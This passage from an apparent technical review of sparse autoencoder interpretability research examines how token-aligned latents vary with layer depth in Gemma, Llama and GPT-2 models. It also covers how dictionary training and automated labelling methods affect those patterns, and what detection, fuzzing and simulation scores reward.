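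| Entropy of top 100 | below 0.550 | 0.0006 | 0.084 |

The output list of latent 7099 contains several spellings of "your" and "Your", and equivalents in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. Its scores fall from 88.4 for the top token to 53.5 for the tenth, and its entropy of 0.0006 means the top token has more than 99.99% of the softmax. Latent 0 promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "cold", which is closer to a small concept than to a word. A third latent in the sample, 16382, promotes "Ex", "EX", "exh" and "exc", which have little in common except their letters, but it counts as much towards the pass rate as the other two.

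To check the classification, Liu and Deng gave Llama 3 70B Instruct the top five tokens of each of 2,000 latents per layer and asked whether the tokens express one coherent meaning. They did this at eight layers for each list in each model. Llama's answers agreed well with the criteria, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But half of the latents passed all three criteria and the other half failed all three, so the check left out borderline cases. Llama was also given no text, so its answers apply to the token lists and not to the labels the latents would get.

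### The curves in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

In both Gemma models, the share of latents with a token-aligned output list is high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again towards the end. The share for input lists follows a similar U-shape. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output share instead starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the final layer, while the input share starts very high and is negligible after the first third of the model.

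| Model | Embedding and unembedding | Output list, mean share | Input list, mean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | One shared matrix | 24.01% | 24.66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | One shared matrix | 25.62% | 25.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two separate matrices | 20.8% | 8.9% |

The two Llama curves cross at about layer 11 of 32, where each is below 1%. Almost no latent at that depth is tied to particular input or output tokens, which is the strongest support for the claim that latents between the early and late layers do something else. The return to tokens in Llama starts from this low point, about a third of the way through the model, and continues through the remaining layers, so it begins much earlier than the phrase "near the output" suggests.

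The averages in the table mean little by themselves because they depend on the cutoffs. For Gemma 2 9B, the mean share is 50.5% when Liu and Deng set the output cutoffs at the looser 25th percentile, and 10.0% at the stricter 75th. The shape of the curve hardly changes across that range, and the ranking of layers by output share keeps a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original in all three models. Shares also can't be compared between Gemma and Llama, since each model has its own cutoffs.

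The input curves are less reliable. Over the same range, the correlation drops as low as 0.72 for Gemma 2 2B. The entropy criterion also separates latents by tiny differences on the input side. An even spread over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.605, and the input cutoffs for the two Gemma models are 4.6048 and 4.6050, so nearly every latent is close to the maximum. When a latent's token scores are that close together, the entropy mostly reflects the absolute differences between them, which depend partly on the length of the encoder vector. Some of the input curve's shape could therefore come from differences in vector length between layers.

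### Why Gemma's two curves look alike

Latent 7099 shows what a shared matrix does. Its output list comes from multiplying the decoder vector by $W_U$, and "your" comes out on top. For the input list we need the encoder vector. An autoencoder has to write back roughly what it read, so the two vectors of a latent tend to point in similar directions. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 9B model, their average cosine similarity is about 0.8. If latent 7099 is typical, and both vectors have length 1, then

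$$r = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $u$ is a direction at right angles to $w$. Multiplying by the embedding gives

$$W_E\, r = 0.8\, W_E\, w + 0.6\, W_E\, u .$$

Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so $W_E w$ gives the output list again, apart from the normalisation. "Your" would drop from first place only if $u$ gave some other token a very high score, so it probably heads the input list of latent 7099 as well.

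The latent could fire on "your" or just before it, and the two lists would be the same either way. Bloom and Lin found the same problem with latent 18206 at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which also has a shared matrix. In text, this latent fires on names the model has already read, most strongly on the second piece of a split name, such as the "ole" in "Carole". But its output list consists of girls' names, which makes it look like a latent for predicting a name.

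Llama has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so a direction that matches the embedding of "your" needn't match its unembedding, and reading a word involves different directions from producing it. This is Liu and Deng's explanation for the two separate curves, and it is sensible. It also suggests that Gemma's U-shape combines the same two curves, with recognition of inputs in the early layers and preparation of outputs in the late ones. But Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in the comparison with separate matrices, and the dictionaries differ as well. The encoder and decoder vectors are much less alike in Llama Scope than in Gemma Scope, which would make the two lists differ more even with a shared matrix.

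Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used the behaviour of latents to separate the two sides of the U in Gemma. They sampled 100 latents at each layer of both models and gave each latent two scores. The input score measures how many of the tokens on which a latent fires most strongly are also among the top 20 tokens of its output list. This comparison works in Gemma because the model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, but it would be strange in a model with separate matrices. For the output score, they turned the latent up strongly after the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured whether the top tokens of the list became likely to come next.

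Input scores were high in the first half of the model, where output scores were near zero. The reverse was true in the last third, and both scores were low in between. A latent for "primary" at layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues turned it up very far, the model repeated "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A latent for "hair" at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up too far made the model repeat "hair". The two latents have similar output lists, even though the layer 8 latent detects its word in the input and the layer 22 latent makes the model produce its word.

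### What happens when a latent is removed

Liu and Deng tested directly whether lists computed from weights predict latents' effects on the output. They took 100 token-aligned latents at each of eight layers in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on the passage that most strongly activated each latent, stopping where the latent peaked, then set the latent to zero and recorded the change in the score of its top token. For comparison, they zeroed a latent from the same layer that failed all three criteria, had a decoder vector of about the same length and was active at the same position.

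Removing a token-aligned latent changed the score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents. The token-aligned latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. This is partly a result of how the latents were selected, because a latent that points at a token should affect that token more than one that doesn't. The change in the whole next-token distribution is therefore better evidence, and it was far larger for the token-aligned latents. At layer 40 of Gemma 2 9B, the median KL divergence, a measure of how much the distribution changed, was 0.378 for the token-aligned latents and 0.0005 for the comparison latents.

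The effect also grows with depth, as this view predicts. In Gemma it is smallest at layer 20, near the middle, and almost nine times as large at layer 40. In Llama it rises from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30. These are effects at peak activation, so they would presumably be smaller on ordinary text.

The early layers of Gemma are harder to interpret. At layer 5, removing a latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 1.4, more than at layer 20. If early latents only record what the model has read, it is unclear why the next-token scores depend on them this much. Later layers may use the record, since the word just read strongly influences what can follow, including whether it repeats. Liu and Deng report the size of the change but not its direction, so their result doesn't show that early latents promote the tokens on their lists.

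Setting a latent to zero removes only what it writes, so it can't test the input lists, which describe what the latent reads. Arad and colleagues' input scores provide separate evidence for Gemma, but for the early layers of Llama the evidence is the lists themselves and the judge's opinion of them.

### Latents that steer attention

If middle latents are tied to no token, they must do something else. Liu and Deng suggest that many of them direct attention in the next layer. In an attention head, each position produces a query, which represents what it is looking for, and a key, which other positions can match against. A latent's decoder vector can change both. For latent $i$ as the query and latent $j$ as the key, the raw attention score in a head is

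$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} ,$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the two decoder vectors after the head's query and key matrices have transformed them.

In both Gemma models, the average of these scores is negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle, the reverse of the U-shape. In Llama, the average is negative in almost every layer, but its size also peaks in the middle. Liu and Deng point out that the sign doesn't matter, because attention depends only on the differences between scores. The same fact makes the peak less meaningful, because they averaged each query's scores over all keys, and adding a constant to all of a query's scores changes this average without changing the attention weights.

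Their removal experiments give better evidence that such latents exist. They picked out latents that, as queries, give over 95% of their attention in some head to ten other latents. Removing one of these changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison latent, taking the median at each layer tested. In both models, the effect was largest at the earliest layer tested, not in the middle. That was layer 5 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 10 in Llama, although Llama's layer 10 is close to the depth where the fewest latents are tied to tokens.

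A latent can also be both token-aligned and involved in attention. In Gemma and in the upper part of Llama, token-aligned latents play a smaller part in attention than other latents. In the first 11 layers of Llama they can play a larger part, perhaps because the model uses attention to join the pieces of a word. So the evidence supports a middle stretch with few token-aligned latents, but not separate stages of reading words, steering attention and then producing words.

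### From weights to labels

All of this concerns what latents read and write, but an explainer usually works only from passages that activate the latent. None of the tokens that most strongly activate the "hair" latent at layer 22 are on its output list, so a label based on those tokens could describe them correctly and still leave out hair.

In Gemma 2 2B, Boggust and colleagues' descriptions move from word forms to conceptual categories with depth, yet the share of latents with a token-aligned output list rises towards the final layers. These findings are compatible if a latent can activate on a topic and promote a particular word. Many late latents would then be tied to single tokens, as the view holds, but their labels would still describe concepts, at least until the explainer also gets evidence of how a latent affects the model's output.

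Re-tokenizing units are an exception because an explainer can identify them from text. Every strong example for the "stragglers" neuron should contain "stragglers", with "st" marked as active, and an explainer would be very unlikely to miss that. If late layers had many latents of this kind, ordinary labels would return to words and pieces of words even without information from the output side. Such latents should count as lexical in GPT-2 XL, but only 5% of latents at layer 44 do.

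## The view that the pattern depends on the dictionary and the labelling method

A different autoencoder trained on the same layer would divide up the activations differently, and a different explainer would describe the same latent in other words. The third view is that these two choices strongly affect how many latents of each type are counted at a given depth. People who hold this view can accept that early and late layers do different work, but they doubt that the share of word-level or topic latents at a given depth, or even the direction in which that share changes across layers, reflects the model alone.

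### Latents for a single word

In the most direct comparison of dictionaries, Cho and colleagues searched 3.9 million latents in six models for those that respond to a single word and its variants. Single words make a good test case because it is easy to check whether latents in two dictionaries stand for the same word, while matches between topics would be more open to dispute.

The search starts from the 20 tokens that activate a latent most strongly. The top token has to stand out from the runner-up. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations, the gap ratio

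$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

must be at least 0.3. One word and its variants must also fill at least 60% of the 20 places (the latent's purity), and the top token must be a whole word. One latent that passes, in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, responds to "commenting", "commented", "comment" and "comments". Its gap ratio is 0.42 and its purity is 0.81.

Only 364 latents in GPT-2 Small pass. Layer 0 has 331 of them, which is only 1.35% of that layer's latents. Layer 1 has 17, and no later layer has more than four. Cho and colleagues give the total as 1.48%, but they divide the count over all 12 layers by the number of latents in one layer. As a share of all 294,912 latents, the total is 0.12%.

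That is surprisingly low for a dictionary of bare tokens. If almost 99% of its latents fail the test, many must respond to groups of words or to pieces of words. The test probably also rejects some latents that do respond to only one word. For example, a latent that is equally active on "Park" and "park" has a gap ratio of zero.

Looser conditions let in far more latents:

| Minimum gap ratio | Minimum purity | Whole words only | Latents in GPT-2 Small | Share of all latents | Labels that contain the top token |
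|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | No | 12,847 | 4.4% | 41% |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 2.4% | 52% |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 1.4% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 0.12% | 64% |
| 0.40 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.05% | 81% |

The same dictionaries therefore contain 148 single-word latents or nearly 13,000, depending on the definition. The whole-word condition matters most, cutting the count from 4,227 to 364. Those 364 latents are concentrated in layer 0, but the thousands that pass the looser tests may not be.

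The last column of the table shows how often a latent's Neuronpedia label contains its top token. At the main setting, this is true for 64% of the latents that clearly correspond to one word, compared with 8% of other latents. Labels tend to name the word when there is one, but more than a third leave it out even in these very clear cases.

For example, two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B each have a latent at layer 3 for "operatorname", a typesetting command in mathematical documents. One is labelled "mathematical operators and functions" and the other "the string operatorname". Anyone sorting labels by kind would put the first under topics and the second under words.

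### The gap between Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

The 46-fold gap between Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and Llama Scope comes from the same strict test. Cho and colleagues again divide the latent count by the width of one layer, and the ratio is consistent with 23 latents in the Gemma model and one in the Llama model. A second latent in the Llama model would have halved the gap to 23-fold.

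The test also suits Gemma Scope better than Llama Scope. Cho and colleagues point out that Llama Scope's conversion from TopK to a threshold changes the distribution of activations. The gap ratio depends directly on that distribution. The ratio reaches 0.76 in Gemma Scope but only 0.17 in Llama Scope, so a cutoff of 0.3 excludes nearly all of Llama Scope.

Cho and colleagues therefore built a second test that doesn't use activations. It compares a latent's decoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. A latent passes if its best match has a cosine similarity above 0.2 and the gap between its best and second-best matches is larger than for 99% of latents in the same layer. In Llama Scope, 2,872 latents (0.27%) pass, as do 3,759 (0.55%) in Gemma Scope for the 9B model. All 2,872 Llama latents fired on their matched token at least once in a sample of web text, so the matches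 aren't just geometric coincidences.

The difference between the suites is now about twofold. But the test can select only about 1% of the latents in any layer, so it might not show even a tenfold difference between the suites in the number of single-word latents in some layer.

The two suites still differ in where these latents are. In Llama Scope, 60% are in the first six of the 32 layers, and the last layer has one. In Gemma 2 9B, the count falls from 157 at layer 4 to 42 at layers 25 and 26, then rises to 141 at the last layer. This difference probably comes from the models. Gemma uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so the test picks up latents that promote a word as well as latents that detect one.

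### Two dictionaries for the same model

It is fairer to compare dictionaries trained on the same model. For Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, Cho and colleagues ran the decoder test on Google's dictionaries and on a community set trained with BatchTopK. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active latents than others. The table gives the share of latents that pass at five of the layers, calculated from Cho and colleagues' counts.

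| Model and dictionaries | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Google | 0.50% | 0.80% | 0.79% | 0.37% | 0.47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 0.79% | 0.98% | 0.69% | 0.25% | 0.51% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Google | 0.54% | 0.86% | 0.88% | 0.78% | 0.82% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 0.72% | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.45% | 0.49% |

For Gemma 2 2B, the share of token-aligned latents follows roughly the same pattern in both sets of dictionaries, reaching a low point around layer 18 and partly recovering by layer 24. For Gemma 3 1B, the share rises between layers 0 and 6 in Google's dictionaries but falls sharply in the BatchTopK ones. Someone with only Google's set would conclude that token-aligned latents stay common throughout the model, but the BatchTopK set shows a deep dip followed by a recovery.

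This is the best evidence for the third view, because the depth pattern changes when only the dictionaries change. The 1% limit flattens the higher values in the table, but it can't explain a share of 0.09%. The sets also differ in width. Google's has 16,384 latents per layer and the other has 32,768, so the sparsity method isn't necessarily the cause.

Cho and colleagues looked for the cause by removing latents one at a time and measuring how far the model's score for the latent's word fell. Removal had a statistically significant effect in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, but the size of the effect depended on the dictionary. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, Google's dictionary and the BatchTopK dictionary both have a latent for "al", as in "et al." Removing it lowers the score for "al" by 0.38 with Google's dictionary and by 2.72 with the BatchTopK one. The latent is labelled "the word et"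 in Google's dictionary and "et al. citation abbreviation" in the BatchTopK one.

Across 627 pairs of latents for the same word, the BatchTopK latents had larger effects than those from Google's dictionaries, which use JumpReLU. But when Cho and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width that differed only in sparsity method, the JumpReLU latents had larger effects than the TopK ones. The sparsity method alone therefore can't explain the first result. Training text, width and other training details remain possible causes.

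Llama Scope also differs in how removing a single-word latent affects the word's rank. Cho and colleagues measured that rank among all tokens at the same layer after each removal. It stayed within twice its earlier value for 96 to 98% of latents in Llama Scope, and for 62 to 71% in Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. They take this to mean that other latents in Llama Scope carry the same word. If so, counting single-word latents would underestimate how much of that dictionary is about words.

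### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

If the depth pattern came entirely from the method, it should also appear in a model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and random-weight versions of Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

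They trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of each trained model and of several randomised versions. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embedding and unembedding and randomised the rest. A third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for each token every time it appeared, so that the input carried no information about the words.

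Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and tested labels for 100 latents per dictionary. Heap and colleagues report fuzzing scores as the area under an ROC curve, which is the chance that the scorer ranks a correctly highlighted example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlap across the layers, while the control stays near 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions score lower than the trained ones.

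It may seem odd that a random network has latents worth labelling, but a random network still passes its input along. Suppose a vector $x$ is a mixture of a few directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, with weights $z$ that are mostly zero, plus some noise $\epsilon$. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\epsilon .$$

The directions have changed, but the weights $z$ haven't, so the same components are active on the same words. A dictionary can find them again and an explainer can label them. Real layers aren't linear, but in toy experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found that this structure remains and may even become sharper. They leave open which of these effects explains the result in transformers.

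A latent for one word gets a good label whether the word has passed through ten trained layers or ten random ones. High label scores at every layer therefore can't show that the model has learned anything at those layers, let alone that its concepts become more abstract.

### Token distribution entropy

To find a measure that does separate trained from random models, Heap and colleagues looked at how many different tokens each latent responds to. They took the passages that activate a latent most and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

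$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

If all the activation falls on one token, that token's share is 1 and the entropy is 0 bits. If it falls equally on 16 tokens, each share is 1/16 and the entropy is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. A latent with 90% of its activation on one token and 10% on another has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so a few stray activations raise the entropy only slightly.

In the trained models, entropy rises from layer to layer. In the randomised models, it is generally lower and doesn't rise in the same way, as we would expect if their latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Both sets of models had the same dictionary training, text and method of choosing passages, so the method alone can't have produced the rise. People cite this paper for the weakness of automated labels, but it also has some of the best evidence that latents become less tied to input tokens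 with depth.

Entropy only measures spread, and Heap and colleagues say it isn't a direct measure of abstractness. In their control, entropy is high at every layer, although the latents can't stand for anything about the text. A latent for 16 colour words and a latent for 16 unrelated tokens both have an entropy of 4 bits. A latent that fires on "bank" only in passages about money has an entropy of zero, even though the model needs context to produce it.

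The measure covers only the tokens a latent fires on, so it could rise even if latents return to single tokens on the output side. The rise could also reflect a growing number of latents that stand for no clear concept.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the dictionary instead. In one version, they gave each decoder vector a random starting direction, required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction, and trained everything else as usual. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for 200 latents and tested them on whole passages, as in detection scoring. The labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal dictionary. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder vectors at random values, only about 30% of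 latents scored above 0.7.

They conclude that good label scores don't prove that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. This is right for the decoder. But the explainer gets only passages where the latent fires, and the encoder determines which passages those are. The encoder was trained in the version that scored 0.88, so it isn't surprising that its latents were easy to describe.

The limit on the decoder also leaves a lot of room for learning. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have one of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to it, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The poor scores with a random encoder suggest that labels depend on what the dictionary learns about its input. Since the label tests cover a single middle layer, they can't show whether that dependence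 changes with depth.

### Dictionaries trained to find topics

The training objective affects which latents a dictionary learns. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that ordinary dictionaries tend to learn latents for words and syntax because their loss treats each token separately. It does not reward latents for staying stable while a subject runs through a whole paragraph. As an illustration, they list 58 latents for the single word "the", under 0.2% of the total, in one public dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, near the middle of the model.

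Their alternative relies on the fact that words change from token to token while the subject usually doesn't. They reserve 20% of the latents as high-level and add a second loss that applies only to these. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is the list of high-level activations at token $t$ of text $i$, $s$ is cosine similarity and $N$ is the number of texts in the batch, the main part of this loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)} .$$

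The numerator lowers the loss when latents behave alike on neighbouring tokens of the same text. The denominator raises it when they behave alike on tokens from different texts, which prevents the dictionary from achieving a low loss with latents that are always on.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the resulting dictionary makes it easier for a probe to identify the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from. It does about as well as ordinary dictionaries on parts of speech. Its labels score 0.83, the same as the labels for the two ordinary dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues trained for comparison. So dictionaries for the same layer can contain different mixes of concepts and still get the same label score.

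Small changes in training also change the mix of latents. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier token instead of the one just before it. Probe accuracy rose by 0.11 for identifying the question and fell by 0.10 for parts of speech. The new loss changes how common topic latents are, but ordinary dictionaries contain them too. One dictionary for Gemma has latents labelled "court case names" and "vaccines".

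In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this change at layer 21 of Qwen3.5 9B. They trained several dictionaries, each with 65,536 latents, on the same billion tokens. They trained one of these, called Mean-Chunk, to reconstruct the average of the model's activations over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens.

They then drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and had a language model judge ten passages that strongly activated each one. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of its passages shared a stable meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. The high-level share was 17.2% in an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary and 34.8% in Mean-Chunk.

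Guo and colleagues found that the share of semantic latents in GPT-2 XL rises from 18% at layer 8 to 35% at layer 16. The definitions differ, so the match in numbers is a coincidence. Still, changing the training objective at one layer can make as much difference as moving through a sixth of the model's depth.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether latents for kinds of reasoning depend on particular words. They rewrote passages in which a writer abandons one plan for another, removing cues such as "wait". The best latent in Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, compared with under 5% for the best latents in the two ordinary token-level dictionaries. An explainer could reasonably label a token-level latent "changing plans" when it mostly responds to "wait", so some labels in ordinary dictionaries are probably more abstract than the latents they describe.

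Averaging over a stretch of text removes much of the information about individual words, so Mean-Chunk predictably has fewer latents for them. Its result shows that a layer has no single share of abstract latents that every dictionary should find, so its share isn't a better estimate of how abstract layer 21 is. Both teams studied only one layer per model, so their results leave open whether abstraction would rise more or less steeply across layers with another objective.

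### Different methods on one website

The labelling method is another source of variation. Neuronpedia displays labels from several methods, only some of which give the explainer information about a latent's output.

The older approach, Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, adapts a method that OpenAI developed for neurons. As EleutherAI describes the format, the explainer gets a list with one token and its activation on each line. It gets no information about the latent's effect on the next token. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a variant from May 2025, adds the tokens that the latent promotes most. Its instructions also call for brief labels without openings such as "phrases related to", which changes how labels are worded even for the same latents.

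A newer method, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, gives the explainer the token with the highest activation, 24 tokens of text around it and the ten tokens the latent promotes most. Neuronpedia presented it as an improvement on its previous main method, *oai_token-act-pair*. Another version, *np_acts-logits-general*, uses the same evidence with fewer instructions and is meant for more capable explainers. A third, *np_max-act*, leaves out the promoted tokens.

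Mixing these methods could create a depth pattern or hide one. For Arad and colleagues' "hair" latent, an explainer using the older *oai_token-act-pair* might never mention hair, while one using the newer *np_acts-logits-general*, which also gives it output tokens, probably would. If someone used the older method for early layers and the newer one for late layers, labels would seem to return to naming words near the output partly because the method had changed. Using them the other way round could hide a real return.

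The mixture is unlikely to be random either, because users can request new labels, presumably for latents they are studying. For example, latent 119906 at layer 17 of Llama Scope has two labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o-mini wrote "sentences that explain the purpose of a document" with the older method. At a user's request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a different method to write a much longer label, which begins "Explanatory or instructional text that introduces, explains, or guides readers".

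For latent 993 at layer 2 of the same suite, GPT-4o-mini's label on Neuronpedia, again produced with the older method, describes text that discusses the concept of "explanation". At such an early layer, the latent more likely responds to the word itself. The label sounds about as abstract as GPT-4o-mini's label for layer 17. It sounds simpler than Claude's, but much of that difference comes from the explainer and the prompt.

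Labels also depend on which model writes them, even when the method is the same. For the first neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia has two labels from *oai_token-act-pair*. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the neuron as responding to names of people and places, while GPT-5 labelled it as responding to mentions of a specific NBA player and to repeated numerals. Neither label has a score, so a reader has no quick way to choose between them.

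### Trends within one suite and one method

Defenders of a depth pattern can reply that the best studies don't mix methods. Boggust and colleagues and Guo and colleagues each used a single explainer and method across all layers, and Liu and Deng's token lists don't involve labels, so the mixture of labels on Neuronpedia can't explain any of these trends.

This reply answers the labelling objection, but only partly answers the one about dictionaries. A trend in one suite may be absent from another, as with the two sets for Gemma 3 1B. The settings within a suite can also change with depth. For example, Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 Small have far more active latents per token in later layers than at layer 0. The additional latents can represent the context as well as the word, so some of the rise in abstraction could come from the change in sparsity.

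Heap and colleagues avoided this problem by using 32 active latents per token at every layer. Their entropy measure also doesn't depend on an explainer, and it still rose with depth in the trained models.

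## What detection, fuzzing and simulation scores reward in a label

Label scores aren't comparable across layers, even with the dictionary and explainer fixed, because detection, fuzzing and simulation each suit some kinds of label better than others. If latents go from responding to words to responding to topics between two layers, one score can fall while another stays the same, even if the explainer labels both layers equally well.

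### One passage, four labels

The table compares four labels for a latent that fires on exactly one token in a 20-token passage. Each label would lead the scorer to mark different tokens. For fuzzing, we assume that half the trials highlight the active token and the other half highlight one of the other 19 at random.

| Kind of label | Tokens the scorer marks | Detection | Fuzzing, expected accuracy | Simulation, correlation |
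|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | The active token | Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Syntax | Three verbs, including the active one | Correct | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Topic | Five topic words, including the active one | Correct | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Output role | The token after the active one | Correct | 0.47 | −0.05 |

If activations and predictions are all 0 or 1, and the scorer marks $k$ of $n$ tokens including the active one, the correlation is

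$$r = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k\,(n-1)}} .$$

For the topic label, $n$ is 20 and $k$ is 5, so $r = \sqrt{15/95} \approx 0.40$. The four extra words lower this label's simulation score by 60% and its fuzzing score by about a tenth, but don't change its detection score. Adding inactive passages that the scorer correctly leaves blank barely raises the correlation, which can't exceed $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$.

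### Word and syntax labels

A scorer can use a label that names the right word to locate the activation, which is most of what fuzzing and simulation require. The label's detection score also depends on how common the word is. Suppose half the test passages are active, the word appears in all of them and in a share $b$ of the inactive ones, and the scorer accepts every passage that contains it. The detection score is then $1 - b/2$, which is 0.995 if the word appears in 1% of inactive passages and 0.60 if it appears in 80%.

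Syntax labels tend to describe common words, so they are more likely to have this problem. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scores 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. With "is" highlighted, the scorer correctly judged that the label fitted. Without highlights, it rejected some of the passages where the latent fires and accepted others that merely contain a linking verb. The label describes the active tokens well but doesn't describe enough of their context.

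*Automating interpretability with agents* reports a similar contrast at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The label "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing, while "function words in narrative text" scored 39% and 68%. Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the gap to some latents having cleaner activation patterns than others. Word frequency probably matters too, because most random passages contain function words and few contain month names.

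They also grouped 27 latents by the share of total activation that falls on the most common token. Each latent had labels from the standard pipeline, an AI agent that could run experiments, and human experts. The best available label averaged 91.6% for the five most concentrated latents and 76.7% for the five most diffuse. The groups are small, but all the latents come from one layer, so depth can't explain the difference. If latents in later layers are less tied to single words, average scores could fall with depth for this reason alone.

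A more exact label can also score worse. One latent in the sample fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". A human-written label that included all these details scored 59% on detection, while the pipeline's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the qualifications confuse the scorer. Detection therefore partly measures how easily a language model can apply a label, which favors short labels for words.

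### Topic labels

A topic label suits detection because the scorer only has to recognise what a passage is about. For simulation, the scorer also has to find the active tokens. The label for one layer 8 latent in Gemma 2 9B, which describes web addresses containing query parameters, has the same problem. It scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer can easily tell a highlighted link from other highlighted text, but the label doesn't specify which parts of the link activate the latent.

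Embedding scoring, another method that Paulo and colleagues tested, depends even less on individual tokens. It turns the label and each passage into vectors and measures how similar they are. A latent at layer 16 with a label about movement and sequences of actions scores 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the passages mention movement, but in one of them the scorer marked "waited" as active and missed "to close down", where the latent fires. A latent at layer 24 shows the reverse, scoring 0.43 on embedding and 0.73 on simulation. It fires on "plus" in passages about construction costs, potato bread and a comic book, topics that have little in common with its label about logical operators and conjunctions.

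Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, splits the simulation score into a part for choosing the right tokens and a part for choosing the right passages:

$$r = r_{\text{token}}\sqrt{(1-A)(1-P)} + r_{\text{passage}}\sqrt{AP} .$$

Here $r_{\text{token}}$ is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_{\text{passage}}$ is the correlation between the passage averages. $A$ is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between passages, and $P$ is the same share for the predictions.

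If a scorer uses only the topic and predicts the same activation for every token in a passage, the first term of its score is zero and the score can't exceed $\sqrt{A}$. On ordinary web text, $\sqrt{A}$ averages 0.166 for 49 latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. A commercial decision model called Jev scored 0.331 on the same text, with 0.285 coming from the first term, so for these latents simulation mostly measures whether the scorer identifies the right tokens. A topic label loses points on simulation only when the latent is more selective than its topic. If a latent is equally active on every token of its passages and inactive elsewhere, $A$ is 1 and a topic label can get a perfect score.

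The mix of test passages also affects the score. OpenAI's original test for neurons in GPT-2 XL combined the most strongly activating passages with random ones. Chen calculated that knowing only each passage's true average activation would give a score of 0.288 on this test, while GPT-4's actual simulations scored 0.160.

A topic label's fuzzing score depends on where the wrong highlights go. EleutherAI's first version put them on inactive tokens within passages that activate the latent, as in the table above. The scorer then had to tell the active token from other words on the same topic, and EleutherAI found that it failed almost completely to spot wrong highlights. The later versions that Chen examined put the wrong highlights in inactive passages. This makes fuzzing more like detection. The scorer can reject most of the wrong highlights because the passage is off topic, so the topic label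 in the table would score close to 1 instead of 0.89.

### Output-role labels

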